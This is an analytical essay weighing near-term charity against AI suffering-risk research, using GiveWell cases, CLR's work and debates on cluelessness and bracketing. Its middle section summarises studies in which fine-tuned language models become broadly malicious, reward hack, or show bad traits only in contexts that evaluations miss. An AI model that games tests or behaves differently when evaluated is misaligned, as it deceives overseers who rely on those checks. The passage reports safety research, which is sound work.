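Some mistakes go uncorrected for years because nobody re-examines the original data. A 1998 study helped persuade people that microcredit, the lending of small sums to poor people, reduces poverty in Bangladesh, and it became the most influential study of the subject. Economists later re-analysed it and found that the effect on poverty disappeared once they dropped a few extreme values, as NYU DRI's *Our Research* recounts.

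A sound result may also fail to hold in another place or decade. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Eva Vivalt, who found that larger development programmes tend to have smaller effects. They list similar disappointments in education, public health and microfinance. In No Lean Season, people in the new districts had similar incomes, education and migration histories to people in the old ones, so researchers had no obvious warning that the loans would fail there.

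The estimated benefit of giving children vitamin A can depend heavily on a judgement about how well old trial results apply today. GiveWell notes that most of the trials took place 30 to 40 years ago, when deficiency and infectious disease were more common, and that a newer, large trial in India found a much smaller effect. GiveWell therefore counts only part of the benefit found in the older trials. In 2019 it recalculated how far those trials applied and raised that share from 23% to 39% for the charity Helen Keller International, which increased the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness by 69%.

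Publication bias makes it harder to spot failures. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so published results make programmes look more effective than they are. The unsuccessful 2013 trial of No Lean Season was still unpublished when GiveWell removed the programme from its list in 2018. GiveWell knew about the trial, but a donor relying on journals could have read about the two successes without learning of the failure.

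Many programmes are never reassessed. GiveWell approved 131 grants in 2025, according to *GiveWell's 2025 grantmaking*, but it publishes lookbacks only for what *Looking Back to Give Better* calls "select grants". It did not re-estimate VillageReach's cost per death averted because the charity was no longer a candidate for its top list. That was a sensible use of staff time, but as a result nobody learned how far off the original figure of $545 had been.

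### How often evidence changes funding

GiveWell removed two charities from its list of top charities between 2011 and late 2018. It dropped the Against Malaria Foundation in 2013 because it doubted that the charity could use more money soon, and reinstated it the next year. No Lean Season was the only one removed because of new evidence about whether its programme worked. The list was short, with nine charities at the end of 2017, and GiveWell had chosen them for the strength of their evidence, so few removals might mean that it chose well. It could also mean that few of the programmes faced a test they could fail. GiveWell said that very few of the hundreds of organisations it had dealt with had put their programmes through a study as rigorous as the 2017 trial of No Lean Season.

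The well-documented corrections come from the unusual organisations that publish their mistakes. In 2012 GiveWell wrote that most charities it had encountered collected little meaningful data and were especially reluctant to share anything that might cast doubt on their impact. The documented corrections show that relief organisations can correct themselves, but the funder can't infer from them how often an ordinary charity does so.

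They also contain no example of a funder stopping a relief programme because it found that the programme did more harm than good. The evidence made GiveWell less sure of VillageReach, led it to halve its estimate for No Lean Season and raised its opinion of New Incentives. Relief programmes may fail more often by achieving little than by causing harm, which would count in their favour. Or evaluators may miss many harms, including any to wild animals or future generations, because they mostly measure the intended benefits.

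So the premise that near-term relief has useful feedback holds only for some programmes. If the funder moves $500,000, the money should go to organisations that measure effects against a comparison group and publish disappointing results. The funder should also make any expansion conditional on evidence at a larger scale. The Global Innovation Fund planned a similar condition for No Lean Season. It would support at least 30,000 travel subsidies by the end of 2017, and growth towards 90,000 only if a large trial went well. But Evidence Action offered loans to more than 158,000 households while that trial was still under way.

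## What feedback AI suffering-risk research gets, and how its backfire risk can be lowered

S-risk researchers can learn whether their findings are correct and whether AI developers use them, but they cannot observe whether s-risks fall as a result. A funder can still take precautions against funding harmful work, such as requiring outside review before publication, but nobody can confirm from outcomes that the precautions worked.

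A technical project reduces s-risk only if four links hold:

1. The finding holds up when other researchers test it.
2. AI developers adopt it.
3. The behaviour of their AI systems changes as intended.
4. That change makes astronomical suffering less likely.

Researchers can observe the first two within months or years. They can check the third on present AI systems, though not on the future systems that might cause an s-risk. They can only argue about the fourth, because they cannot compare the actual future with one in which nobody did the research.

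Suppose the finding holds up with probability 0.8, and adoption and the change in behaviour each follow with probability 0.5, so all three happen with probability 0.2. If they do, the project either removes 10 units of suffering or adds 10, and the funder puts the probability of the good result between 0.4 and 0.6. The project's expected value is then between −0.4 and +0.4. If researchers later confirm that AI systems have changed as intended, the range widens to between −2 and +2, because the funder now knows that the project has an effect but still doesn't know whether it is good or bad.

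Early feedback therefore mainly helps the funder avoid waste. It helps prevent harm only when the harm can be measured, such as a bad side effect on an AI system's behaviour.

In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni calls a project robust to the extent that the case for it doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, such as ways of backfiring that nobody has thought of yet. He distinguishes two ways a project can go wrong. It fails on implementation if it pushes what it aims to change in the wrong direction, or if its side effects outweigh the benefit. For instance, AI safety work might make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk of AI disempowering humanity. A project fails on outcome if the intended change would not be good even if it were achieved. Tests on AI systems can reveal some implementation failures, but they provide very little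 evidence about whether the intended change would be good.

### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity in London, runs experiments on AI models and does theoretical work on conflict between AIs. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the experiments study the "personas" that language models adopt. CLR worries about traits such as spite, sadism and punitiveness, because an AI with these traits might aim to cause suffering.

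CLR researchers collaborated on the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly malicious. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the experiment and its successors. The original researchers fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) on insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, all unrelated to code. Models in this state can still refuse directly harmful requests, so the effect differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

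Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in three families of models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), and a very small addition to a model's weights was enough to cause it. CLR reports finding that examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the task, can also cause emergent misalignment, as can training data that display no misaligned behaviour.

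Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that models fine-tuned on a narrow task became more misaligned on some evaluation questions than on others. They varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example. But they could partly predict a fine-tuned model's alignment on particular questions from the original model's internal activity.

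Not every model that learns to cheat becomes malicious. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* examined a model that had learned to reward hack and found no malicious persona in its reasoning and no misaligned behaviour on some of the standard evaluations.

CLR then led work on a remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues added a short instruction to the training data that asked for the unwanted trait, then tested the model without the instruction. The model showed much less of the trait than one trained on the unmodified data. In a toy experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction during training was "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. One explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's default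 behavior less.

A team in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic independently developed the same technique, training a model on examples of code that cheats on its tests. When the training prompts openly asked for cheating, the model later wrote correct solutions to ordinary requests.

CLR has found a problem with this evidence. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) showed that a model trained with a fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, may express what it has learned only when that prompt is present. Some of the apparent success of inoculation therefore comes from removing the prompt, which can suppress good traits along with bad ones. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the effect this explained. Rewording the prompts sometimes brought the good traits back, but often made the technique much worse at suppressing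 the bad ones.

CLR had promoted a technique, and the following year its own staff published evidence that earlier tests had overstated the technique's benefits. This correction resembles the better ones in near-term relief, and it was possible because anyone with the data and a model can rerun the experiment.

The forum post *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* reports that Anthropic uses the technique in production, and that it often greatly reduces reward hacking but usually does not eliminate it. It is less clear how well the technique transfers to other kinds of misbehaviour. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that general instructions worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. When researchers trained models on fixed examples, however, they needed instructions that described the particular way of cheating. Developers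 can write such instructions only if they foresee how the model will misbehave.

None of this shows whether inoculation prompting lowers s-risk. Cheating on coding tests is very different from sadism, and a future AI may acquire cruel traits in some other way. The technique could also backfire in the way DiGiovanni describes. Anthropic's team presents it as an alternative to better oversight of training, which can be difficult or expensive. A developer with this cheaper option might spend less on oversight and miss a more dangerous fault. Nobody has shown that this happens, and tests of the model would not reveal whether it does.

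### Safe Pareto improvements

Theoretical work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) starts from the worry that very capable AIs could commit themselves to demands they cannot withdraw. In an example from CLR's April 2026 research agenda, two AIs each commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource. If neither sees the other's commitment in time, their successors are stuck with incompatible demands.

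A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Suppose agent A demands 50% of the influence over a future AI's values, while agent B demands 80% and has committed to setting off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so bargaining fails and B sets off the device. Under an SPI, both keep their demands but agree in advance that, if bargaining fails, each will try to seize control without using such devices, which makes the resulting conflict less terrible for both.

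Another kind of SPI uses a surrogate goal. An agent designs its successor to care slightly more about some new, otherwise unimportant thing than about what the agent really values. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor then has reason to threaten that thing, and little of real value is lost if they carry out the threat. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working at CLR, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

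CLR considers SPIs unusually robust for two reasons. The parties don't need to agree on what division is fair. And if they make the same demands as before, an SPI doesn't make conflict more likely or either side easier to exploit.

The second reason may fail, because an agent that expects an SPI to soften any conflict has less to lose from demanding more. Other agents may foresee this and refuse to take part. The parties may also insist on different SPIs, which recreates the bargaining problem. In their 2024 paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, agents will each prefer to use the same SPI. One assumption is that the agents commit independently. CLR's agenda lists several of these assumptions as open questions and says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it invites exploitation.

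Theoretical work can therefore get feedback on whether its arguments are sound. Carlsmith explains in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* why this feedback is weaker than feedback from experiments. People have a good record of evaluating ordinary empirical science, but they check conceptual research mostly by thinking about it.

CLR acknowledges that promoting SPIs might undermine them. Its 2025 review says that staff had refined their understanding of when this could happen, and the agenda describes a possible mechanism. CLR wants to discourage AIs from making hasty commitments that would rule out an SPI later. But the same advice could delay commitments that support SPIs, and surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. An ordinary safety rule could also block surrogate goals. If developers forbid an AI to change its values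 without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone, the surviving AI can never adopt a surrogate goal because no one is left to approve it.

The closest this research gets to practical feedback is testing current models. CLR looks for models that endorse commitments incompatible with SPIs or reason badly about them. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) concentrates on unambiguous mistakes, which avoids training models to agree with CLR on disputed questions. But according to the agenda, it is unclear how well evidence from current AIs will apply to future ones. The field also has only about 2.5 full-time staff.

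| Link | Inoculation prompting | Safe Pareto improvements |
|---|---|---|
| The finding holds up | Two teams found that it works, but CLR later found that part of the effect had another cause | Proofs exist, but researchers are still examining their assumptions |
| Developers adopt it | Anthropic reportedly uses it | CLR was still preparing its case to AI companies in 2026 |
| AI behaviour changes | Reward hacking often falls, but usually does not disappear | CLR has begun testing current models |
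| S-risk falls | Unobservable | Unobservable, and promotion might backfire |

### Unpublished research and strategic readiness

The research closest to s-risks can be the hardest for outsiders to check. CLR has studied which training conditions might make an AI spiteful, including whether a model trained on zero-sum games would become spiteful in other settings. It had not published this work by the time of its 2025 review. There may be reason to keep a reliable method of producing spite private, because it could help a malicious developer. But secrecy also prevents other researchers from finding mistakes, and their scrutiny is the best feedback that s-risk research gets.

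The same difficulty affects the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) work on backfire, which it calls strategic readiness. CLR's *2025 Plans* describes this as understanding when and how to push for technical interventions, partly by working through near-future scenarios. By the end of 2025, CLR had developed ways to assess whether its projects would reduce s-risks or make things worse, but most of this research was not public. For 2026, it planned to identify the conditions under which developers could safely use its work on personas and SPIs, monitor events that would signal readiness, and hire a researcher so that the work could continue.

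The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes research in two streams, personas and SPIs, and does not mention strategic readiness. One of that summer's eight research fellows was working on the broader strategy of reducing s-risks. Work on strategic readiness may have continued in private, but it is the part of CLR's programme that donors have the least information for judging, and it deals most directly with the fourth link.

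Other public information adds little. CLR's *Transparency* page, updated in October 2026, names its main funders and links to its budgets, the latest for 2025. The budgets show how much CLR planned to spend but contain no evidence about s-risk. Mia Taylor, CLR's interim research director, left in August 2025 because she expected to do more good on other longtermist priorities. Her departure is a small clue, since she presumably knew the unpublished work, but it reflects one person's judgement and does not imply that she thought the research harmful.

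A funder considering a large grant could ask to read the private assessments in confidence, or pay an independent researcher to read them. The $500,000 in question is more than the $400,000 CLR wanted to raise for 2026, so the funder is in a good position to ask.

### Choosing projects and setting conditions

Narrow projects may have a lower risk of backfiring because they affect fewer things at once. But DiGiovanni notes that they rely on a specific account of how an s-risk would arise. If that account omits something important, researchers may greatly overestimate the benefit. Even supporters of SPIs, which are about as targeted as s-risk work gets, worry about side effects.

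The funder can also pay for research before paying anyone to promote it. For SPIs, a grant might cover theory and tests on current models, while the funder holds back money for persuading AI companies until researchers have met certain conditions. One condition could be that researchers have determined whether surrogate goals must come before other commitments. Another could be that developers can make room for SPIs without weakening their existing safeguards. Such conditions guard against known ways of backfiring, and they work best if the funder writes them down before anyone has an interest in declaring them met.

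A funder can stage grants in the same way, for example by releasing $100,000 for an experiment and the remaining $400,000 only if an independent group reproduces the result. This limits waste if the finding is wrong but, like a pilot, offers little protection once the first stage has made a dangerous idea public. Short grants also make it harder for a small organisation to hire. CLR aims to hold 12 months of reserves, and a promising researcher may not accept a job that depends on the next stage.

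Outside review can prevent this kind of harm only if it comes before publication. For example, CLR held a workshop in February 2026 on its proposals for AI companies, where outside participants urged it to clarify the theory and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR included both in the agenda it published in April.

The value of review depends on whether reviewers can tell good projects from harmful ones. With the odds used earlier, a project has a 51% chance of removing 10 units of suffering and a 49% chance of adding 10, so it is worth 0.2 on average. If reviewers block half of the harmful projects and a tenth of the beneficial ones, the average value per proposal rises to 2.14 (0.51 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.49 × 0.5 × 10). If they block 30% of both kinds, it falls to 0.14. Even mediocre judgement would make review very worthwhile, but the funder cannot measure the reviewers' accuracy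 because nobody learns which projects were harmful.

The choice of reviewers matters for the same reason. CLR reports broad support for SPI work among people who have thought a lot about conflict risks, but many of them may share its assumptions. A game theorist who is sceptical of s-risks, or a safety engineer at an AI company, might notice different problems.

### Measurable proxies

The funder could also judge a project by whether it changes something measurable in a way that should make s-risks less likely. For technical work, the measure might be how often a model gives malicious answers. For broader work, it could be protective factors such as low political polarisation and stable democracy. DiGiovanni argues that compromise would let even a minority who care about powerless beings prevent a good deal of suffering, and that stable democracies make it harder for malevolent people to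 take power.

Progress on such proxies would give a funder early evidence that a project is achieving something. But a proxy can improve while the goal gets worse, as in DiGiovanni's example of growing moral concern for other beings.

Riché and Warncke's experiments demonstrate a technical version of the problem. A model that has learned to show a bad trait only in certain contexts will score well on an evaluation that lacks those contexts. A developer who trusts the score may then release a model that behaves badly in use.

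Before a grant begins, a funder can reduce this danger by choosing one measure that should improve and another that would reveal a foreseeable harm. For inoculation prompting, the first might be the rate of malicious answers across many contexts, including ones that resemble training. The second might be how much developers spend on overseeing training. If malicious answers became rarer but spending on oversight fell, the funder would have a reason to stop. The funder can't choose a measure for harms that no one has foreseen.

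### Waiting and capacity building

The funder could invest the money now and spend it once researchers understand the risks better. How long the funder should wait depends on when advanced AI arrives. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, to arrive in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

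A five-year wait would end in 2031. If AI systems that could lock in the future arrive around 2030, the funder will have missed the chance to influence them. If they arrive around 2050, the funder will still have nearly two decades to act on much better information. The funder will also learn little by waiting unless somebody else pays for the research in the meantime.

Capacity building avoids that last problem. It means training people, gathering knowledge and forming relationships so that others can act later, when they know more about the risks but have less time to prepare. Much of CLR's current work is of this kind. In its 2025 plans, CLR classed the experiments on language models as capacity-building research because they would develop expertise and connections with AI companies. In 2026 it took on eight summer fellows, supervised 15 people through a mentoring programme and organised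 a four-week course on SPIs. A funder can count the graduates and see where they go to work.

Whether they will reduce s-risks is as uncertain as before. DiGiovanni objects that people understand the possible consequences of any capacity-building project only very coarsely, and that these could include large side effects on the events that lock in the future. For example, a trained researcher might join an AI company and help it build dangerous systems sooner. In an online exchange, a defender of capacity building replied that much of its value lies in letting people respond to considerations nobody has thought of yet, so ignorance of those considerations should count in its favour. DiGiovanni answered that this doesn't help if side effects still dominate the result.

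The defender is right that trained people are more flexible than published ideas, because they can change course when the evidence changes. But that flexibility helps only if later evidence shows which course is better and the people trained still want to reduce suffering by then. DiGiovanni's objection also applies well beyond s-risk research. He thinks side effects probably dominate the consequences of donating to the Against Malaria Foundation too, so a funder who accepts his argument cannot avoid the problem by moving the money to near-term relief.

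## What near-term feedback leaves unmeasured

A charity that hands out malaria nets can estimate how many children it saves, but it can't measure what those children and their descendants will do over the next thousand years. If unknown long-run effects are a reason to distrust AI s-risk research, they are also a reason to distrust near-term relief. This objection weakens the case for moving the $500,000.

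Cluelessness means having no justified view on whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative. A funder who is merely unsure might put the chance that a project does good at 51% and act on that estimate, but a clueless funder has no grounds for choosing 51% over 49%.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes harmless uncertainty about the future from a troubling kind. Her example of the harmless kind is helping an old woman across the road. The help changes both people's timing on the way home, which slightly delays or speeds up everyone they meet. If one of those people conceives a child that day, a difference of a few seconds will almost certainly mean a different sperm and so a different child. Everything that child does is then a consequence of the help.

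Greaves argues that such effects spread rather than fade, because each generation contains more people whose existence depends on the original act. The good and bad effects partly cancel out, but the remainder keeps growing, as in a random walk. Someone who tosses a coin 10,000 times, stepping forward for heads and back for tails, ends up about 80 steps from the start on average. After a million tosses, the average distance is about 800 steps. The remaining effects will probably outweigh the value of one person getting safely across a road.

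In cases of simple cluelessness, nobody can know whether an act's remaining effects will be good or bad overall, but Greaves thinks this should not affect the decision. For every story in which helping a woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which refusing to help her does. The two stories deserve equal probabilities, so they cancel out when we compare the expected value of helping with that of refusing.

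Greaves's argument relies on the principle of indifference, under which people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle has a bad reputation because the resulting probabilities can depend on how one divides the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book could put the chance that it is red at one half (red or not red) or at one tenth (one of ten colours). Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails but thinks a restricted version still holds when two possibilities mirror each other exactly, as the two stories about the dictator do.

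In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think one option's long-run effects will tend to be much better, different reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Saving a child adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years, and that person may have children. A fall in child deaths also changes how many children families choose to have. If the population grows as a result, that might be good or bad, and the arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few don't simply cancel out. Greaves also reports a worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide less health care and citizens may demand less of it.

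In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Mogensen combines this problem with the permissive rule that Bradley and Steele prefer for ranges of probabilities. He concludes that many of the priority rankings that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, propose conflict with reasonable assumptions about choice under uncertainty. Under such a rule, a donor may be free to give to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, even though malaria nets do far more immediate good.

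The funder can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing relief that has little effect on population. Treating the pain of dying patients adds far fewer people to the world than preventing malaria does. But patients who recover from chronic pain may go back to work, earn more and eat more meat, and a clinic's records wouldn't show whether farm animals suffered as a result.

### Unmeasured effects within a few years

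The consistency objection doesn't depend on distant centuries. DiGiovanni has applied it to work on behalf of animals, where the unmeasured effects can arrive as quickly as the intended ones. He thinks uncertainty about the near term is much more manageable than uncertainty about the far future, because advocates have feedback, comparable past projects and intuitions formed on problems of similar complexity. Even so, he identifies several effects that could turn a well-run programme into a harmful one:

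- Farming takes up land where wild animals would otherwise live. If people eat less beef and pasture returns to nature, the number of wild animals may rise, and many of them may have lives full of suffering.
- People who give up beef may eat chicken, fish or shrimp instead. These animals are much smaller, so the same amount of food requires many more of them.
- A donation can displace another donor's money. If the funder fills one charity's budget, someone who would have supported it may give to a more harmful charity.

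A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that, once noticed, reverses the conclusion about whether an intervention does good. The first two effects may be crucial considerations, because either could turn a campaign against beef from a success into a failure. The campaign's own figures would not measure either effect, so if beef sales fell by a tenth, the campaigners would record a success whatever happened to insects and shrimp.

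Advocates disagree about how much weight to give wild animals. Some argue that a society that treats farm animals better will eventually help wild animals too, which would make up for any harm to them in the meantime. DiGiovanni finds this argument weak because the harm would come soon and fairly directly, while the benefit depends on a long chain of social changes that could go wrong in unforeseen ways. The harm also varies with the kind of land, and he considers reducing pasture the clearest case of backfire. Reducing cropland might spare insects painful deaths from pesticides, which could offset the growth in their numbers.

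Displacement can make a gift harmful on balance even when the funder understands both charities well. Suppose that a gift to charity A does 10 units of good if no other donor reacts. If another donor responds by moving the same amount from charity A to charity B, charity A gains nothing and charity B does 60 units of harm with the extra money. At a 10% chance of displacement, the gift is worth +3 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60). At 20% it is worth −4. The funder therefore needs to know whether the chance is above or below one in seven, but donors rarely announce what they would otherwise have done. GiveWell has faced a similar problem with government budgets. It assumed that governments would otherwise spend the money its top charities could attract about 75% as cost-effectively as giving cash to poor people, and admitted that it had little confidence in the figure.

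DiGiovanni's main example is a hypothetical campaign to improve the lives of farmed chickens. The reform makes chicken and eggs more expensive, so some customers switch to other food. The donor guesses that the reform would reduce each chicken's suffering by 5% to 30%. For every year of chicken suffering it affects, the reform might also add 0.5% to 25% of a year of suffering among farmed fish and shrimp. The upper figure is high partly because farmed fish spend so long in captivity.

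| | Fish and shrimp suffering rises by 0.5% | It rises by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken suffering falls by 5% | 4.5% less suffering | 20% more suffering |
| Chicken suffering falls by 30% | 29.5% less suffering | 5% less suffering |

Three of the four combinations favour the reform, and the midpoints of the two ranges would give a net reduction of nearly 5%. DiGiovanni still thinks the donor has no good basis for a verdict, because the evidence doesn't support the midpoints over other figures in the ranges. The calculation also assumes that a year of suffering is equally bad for a shrimp and a chicken, which is another guess.

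Unlike uncertainty about the distant future, this uncertainty might shrink with research. If economists showed that fish and shrimp suffering rises by less than 5%, the reform would reduce suffering overall at every figure the donor considers plausible for chickens. DiGiovanni says he isn't sure such evidence is out of reach. So a funder who moves money into farm welfare could pay for studies of what people eat after a reform, as well as visits to check that farms have carried it out.

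### Tests for relief that survives this uncertainty

DiGiovanni proposes that donors should prefer a programme to doing nothing only if it passes three tests:

1. The donor has looked for ways in which it could backfire, and has counted every harm that is at least as well supported as the benefits.
2. The benefits outweigh those harms on every reasonable way of weighing them, so the verdict doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.
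3. The verdict stays the same after every reasonable adjustment for considerations that nobody has thought of.

The chicken reform fails the second test. A programme with a fairly modest benefit could pass it if the possible harms were smaller still.

The third test deals with unawareness, which means not having thought of some relevant possibility at all. DiGiovanni argues that discovering any one of these "unknown unknowns" would change a donor's estimate in a particular direction, so there is no reason to expect them to balance exactly. He therefore objects to ignoring them on the ground that they are as likely to be good as bad. He also rejects the suggestion by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky that common-sense views often predict what unknown unknowns will turn out to imply.

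Donors can ask where surprises are most likely, even if they can't list them in advance. DiGiovanni expects more surprises when a programme works through many unfamiliar steps. He compares a welfare reform with a campaign to stop companies from building new factory farms. Earlier reforms sometimes disappointed because hens injured themselves in cage-free barns or workers stunned animals badly before slaughter, and the next reform might fail in some other way. Animals that are never born in a factory farm can't suffer there, so this part of the case for blocking construction has fewer steps that could fail. The campaign could still affect wild animals or shift production elsewhere, so DiGiovanni assumes for the comparison that neither option has well-supported effects on other species.

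The tests compare a programme only with doing nothing. In DiGiovanni's illustration, the reform's value lies between −1 and +1, while blocking construction is worth +0.5. Blocking construction is better than doing nothing, but the donor can't say it is better than the reform, which might be worth +1. DiGiovanni would still favour blocking construction, on the intuition that a donor should prefer an option that is clearly better than at least one alternative.

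His tentative recommendation is more humane slaughter of farmed invertebrates such as insects and shrimp, or research on how to achieve it. Invertebrate farms use little land, so changes in production have less effect on wild animals. If prices rise, customers will probably switch to larger animals, which means fewer deaths for the same amount of food. Even this recommendation depends on how an invertebrate's suffering compares with a larger animal's. A funder who left s-risk research because of unmeasured harms, and applied that standard consistently, might end up funding prawn stunning rather than the malaria nets and pain clinics that make near-term relief look dependable.

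DiGiovanni doesn't apply the tests to every effect. More humane slaughter might make people complacent about exploiting other beings and so contribute to the mistreatment of astronomical numbers of digital minds, or it might widen people's moral concern and prevent that mistreatment. He sets both possibilities aside because he thinks uncertainty about them should not override the benefit to the animals, but he admits that it is hard to say precisely which effects a donor may set aside.

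### Bracketing

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, offer a principle for deciding this. DiGiovanni is one of the co-authors. Bracketing means basing a decision on the effects one can assess and setting aside those about which one is clueless. In the version they prefer, a donor comparing two options proceeds as follows:

1. Find a group of beneficiaries for whom the donor can compare the options, meaning that no two probabilities in the donor's range give opposite verdicts on the group's total welfare.
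2. Add other beneficiaries to the group until adding any more would make the comparison impossible.
3. Repeat this for every group that the donor could build in this way.
4. Prefer an option if it is at least as good as the other for all of these groups and better for at least one.

They illustrate the rule with invented numbers for Mogensen's choice between malaria nets and wishes. A donation for nets gives 10 units of benefit to a child at risk of malaria, and a donation for wishes gives 1 unit to a sick child. Future generations lose 100 units if the world depletes its resources and gain 50 if it does not. The chance of depletion is 30% if the donor pays for wishes. If the donor pays for nets, it is somewhere between 30% and 80%, because a larger population might use more resources.

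| Expected benefit | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to +5 | −60 to +15 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | +5 | +6 |

The totals don't show which option is better, because the value of nets ranges from well below +6 to well above it. For the two children alone, nets are better by 10 to 1. Adding future generations would make the comparison impossible, so only the children count, and the donor should pay for nets.

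A simpler rule would consider beneficiaries one at a time and drop everyone for whom the better option is unclear. Kollin and colleagues reject it because it can recommend an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit and either Ben or Cara 10 units. Option B gives Ann nothing but gives 20 units to whichever of Ben and Cara would have missed out under A. If the donor has no idea which of them that is, the simpler rule drops both and picks A for Ann's sake, although B always does 20 units of good and A only 11. The preferred rule keeps all three because their combined welfare is higher under B in either case.

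The rule can favour near-term relief because people usually know less about what helps future beings than about what helps present ones. The earlier example compared a small relief programme with perfect feedback to an s-risk programme with stakes 1,000 times as large. When the s-risk programme's probability of doing good could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, only relief was sure to have a positive expected value. Under bracketing, the funder sets future beings aside and chooses relief.

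If the funder can defend a range that starts at 0.51, the s-risk programme is worth far more than relief across the whole range. The funder can then compare the options for future beings too, so bracketing favours the research, unless relief itself has large unknown effects on the future. Bracketing can guide a clueless funder, but it doesn't help the funder decide whether they are clueless.

Kollin and colleagues quote the longtermists Greaves and William MacAskill, who wrote in 2021 that no plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for focusing on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill doubted, for instance, that any reasonable probability function would imply that efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. Even someone who knows that a lasting catastrophe would be bad may not know which actions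 make it less likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon. Unawareness widens the range of reasonable probabilities further, because a careful forecaster would reserve some probability for possibilities they have not thought of, and there is no principled way to decide how much.

Bracketing doesn't exclude all AI work. A reader of the proposal pointed out that if AI might soon kill the people who receive malaria nets, work to prevent this would also help present people. DiGiovanni replied that a donor would still have to show that a specific project lowers the risk and helps present beings more cheaply than the best animal charities. Most s-risk research is further from meeting these conditions, because its intended beneficiaries are mainly future beings.

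### How the grouping of effects changes the verdict

Bracketing can't rank two options when each is better for a different group. For example, the chicken reform is better for a group built around the chickens but worse for one built around the fish and shrimp. The donor can't merge the groups without becoming clueless about the overall effect, so neither option ranks higher. The same happens if a campaign against meat spares farm animals but increases the number of suffering wild ones. Bracketing therefore supports near-term relief only where the beings it harms don't form a separate group that counts against it.

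The verdict also depends on what the donor sorts into groups. Bracketing again gives no answer if the donor groups individual people, though that seems natural. Almost any action changes who will be born, so the donor can build one group from all the happy people who will exist only if the donor chooses nets, and another from all those who will exist only if the donor chooses wishes. These groups support opposite choices.

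Bracketing by regions of space and time, rather than by individuals, avoids this difficulty. Some patch of the Earth in the year 3000 may contain a happy person under either option. The donor doesn't know which option is better for that patch, so they set it aside and decide based on the regions they understand. But it is hard to see why a patch of space and time should matter morally. Clifton, one of the co-authors, acknowledges that bracketing by individuals is better motivated but tends to give no verdict, while bracketing by regions gives the intuitive verdicts but lacks a moral rationale. This is part of the reason he isn't fully convinced by bracketing.

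The rule can also rank three options in a circle. The donor may set aside different beneficiaries in each pairwise comparison, and so prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with these preferences might make a series of trades that leaves them with a slightly worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by first ruling out any plan that is worse on total expected value at every probability, then applying bracketing to the rest.

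New evidence might make it possible to assess beneficiaries whom the funder now sets aside. Kollin and colleagues admit that their rule for a series of decisions may fail to recommend gathering such evidence, even when it seems clearly worthwhile. A funder who relied on bracketing alone might move all the money to relief and never pay for the research that could show whether this was a mistake.

### Vinding's replies

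Magnus Vinding, who writes on the ethics of suffering, is not convinced that people are bound to be clueless about the total consequences of their actions, but his *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* considers what would follow if they were. Suppose someone gives 95% of their moral confidence to a theory on which every consequence counts, however remote, and 5% to a theory on which only the consequences they can realistically assess count. Given cluelessness, the first theory favours no option over any other, while the second favours reducing suffering where they can. They should therefore do so, since the first theory gives them no reason not to. The argument works even if they give the second theory far less than 5%.

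He gives several reasons to find the second theory at least slightly plausible. Nearly everyone would help a person in agony in front of them without first working out the consequences for later centuries. And if people can only have a duty to do what they can, they can't have a duty to steer events they have no way to predict.

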